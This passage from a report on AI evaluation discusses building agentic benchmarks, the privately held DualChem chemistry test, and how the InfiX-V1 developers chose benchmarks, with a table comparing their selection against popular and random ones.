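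Steunebrink identifies two main engineering difficulties. The first is giving each attempt a fresh copy of the environment in which the agent works. If one attempt at the parcel task left an order in Rob's account, the next agent might find it and have nothing to do. The second is writing rubrics for work that has no single correct answer. Steunebrink recommends trying them out with human judges and on control submissions, such as answers that ought to fail. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench, an agent test, counts empty responses as successes, a fault that such a control would have caught.

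*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) suggests reusing existing tasks, environments and tools, which leaves more time for expert input and validation. But reused tasks may have old faults or may already have been exposed to models, and Bean and colleagues recommend acknowledging the limitations of reused data.

DualChem is a recent example of a commissioned test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI, which builds AI tests, developed it with NIST's AI centre. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts put together 600 questions about procedures that could serve good or harmful purposes, and the makers kept the data private. The best models answered about 67% correctly, which leaves some room to measure improvement.

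Chemistry tests already existed, but Scale says they focused on openly harmful requests. A catalogue that labelled tests only by topic would have shown chemistry as covered. The gap would have appeared only if the catalogue had also recorded how obvious each question's harmful purpose was.

### Whether metadata has changed anyone's choice

No published case seems to show that labels for topic or reasoning type changed a program's choice of tests. DARPA intended its labels to guide future tasks, but Santos and colleagues don't report that the labels did so. FedScoop's account of DualChem describes discussions between Scale and the government but doesn't mention a search of benchmark records.

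The closest example is *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new language model. Its developers counted how many of 24 other developers' reports used each of 44 candidate tests. They also measured how noisy and reliable the scores were and how similarly the tests ranked models. They kept popular tests, chose one from each group of near-duplicates, and dropped tests that were both unpopular and poor, which left 23. They rejected MMLU and HumanEval, among others, and replaced these two with cleaner versions.

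The developers kept four tests that failed their own quality standard, including GPQA-Diamond and ARC's Challenge Set, because other developers report scores on them and they wanted results to be comparable. They warn readers not to give much weight to small differences on these four tests.

They then compared their selection with the most popular tests and with 5,000 random selections:

| | Their selection | Most popular tests | Random average | Middle 90% of random selections |
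|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models reliably separated | 74.6% | 71.9% | 71.8% | 67.7–75.8% |
| Reliability | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.842–0.891 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.409 | 0.376 | 0.337–0.417 |

Their selection was better than the popular tests on all three measures, but well within the range of the random selections. Some improvement was expected anyway, because they had used much the same measures to choose the tests.

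*InfiX-V1* shows that recorded properties can change a list of tests, though the benefits were modest. Most of these properties came from models' scores rather than from descriptions of the items. The only subject labels were four broad domains, such as mathematics and code, which the developers used to decide which tests to compare for overlap.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Before consulting a catalogue, a testing program could publish a list of the tests it plans to run or commission. It could then publish the final list and identify the catalogue record that prompted each change.
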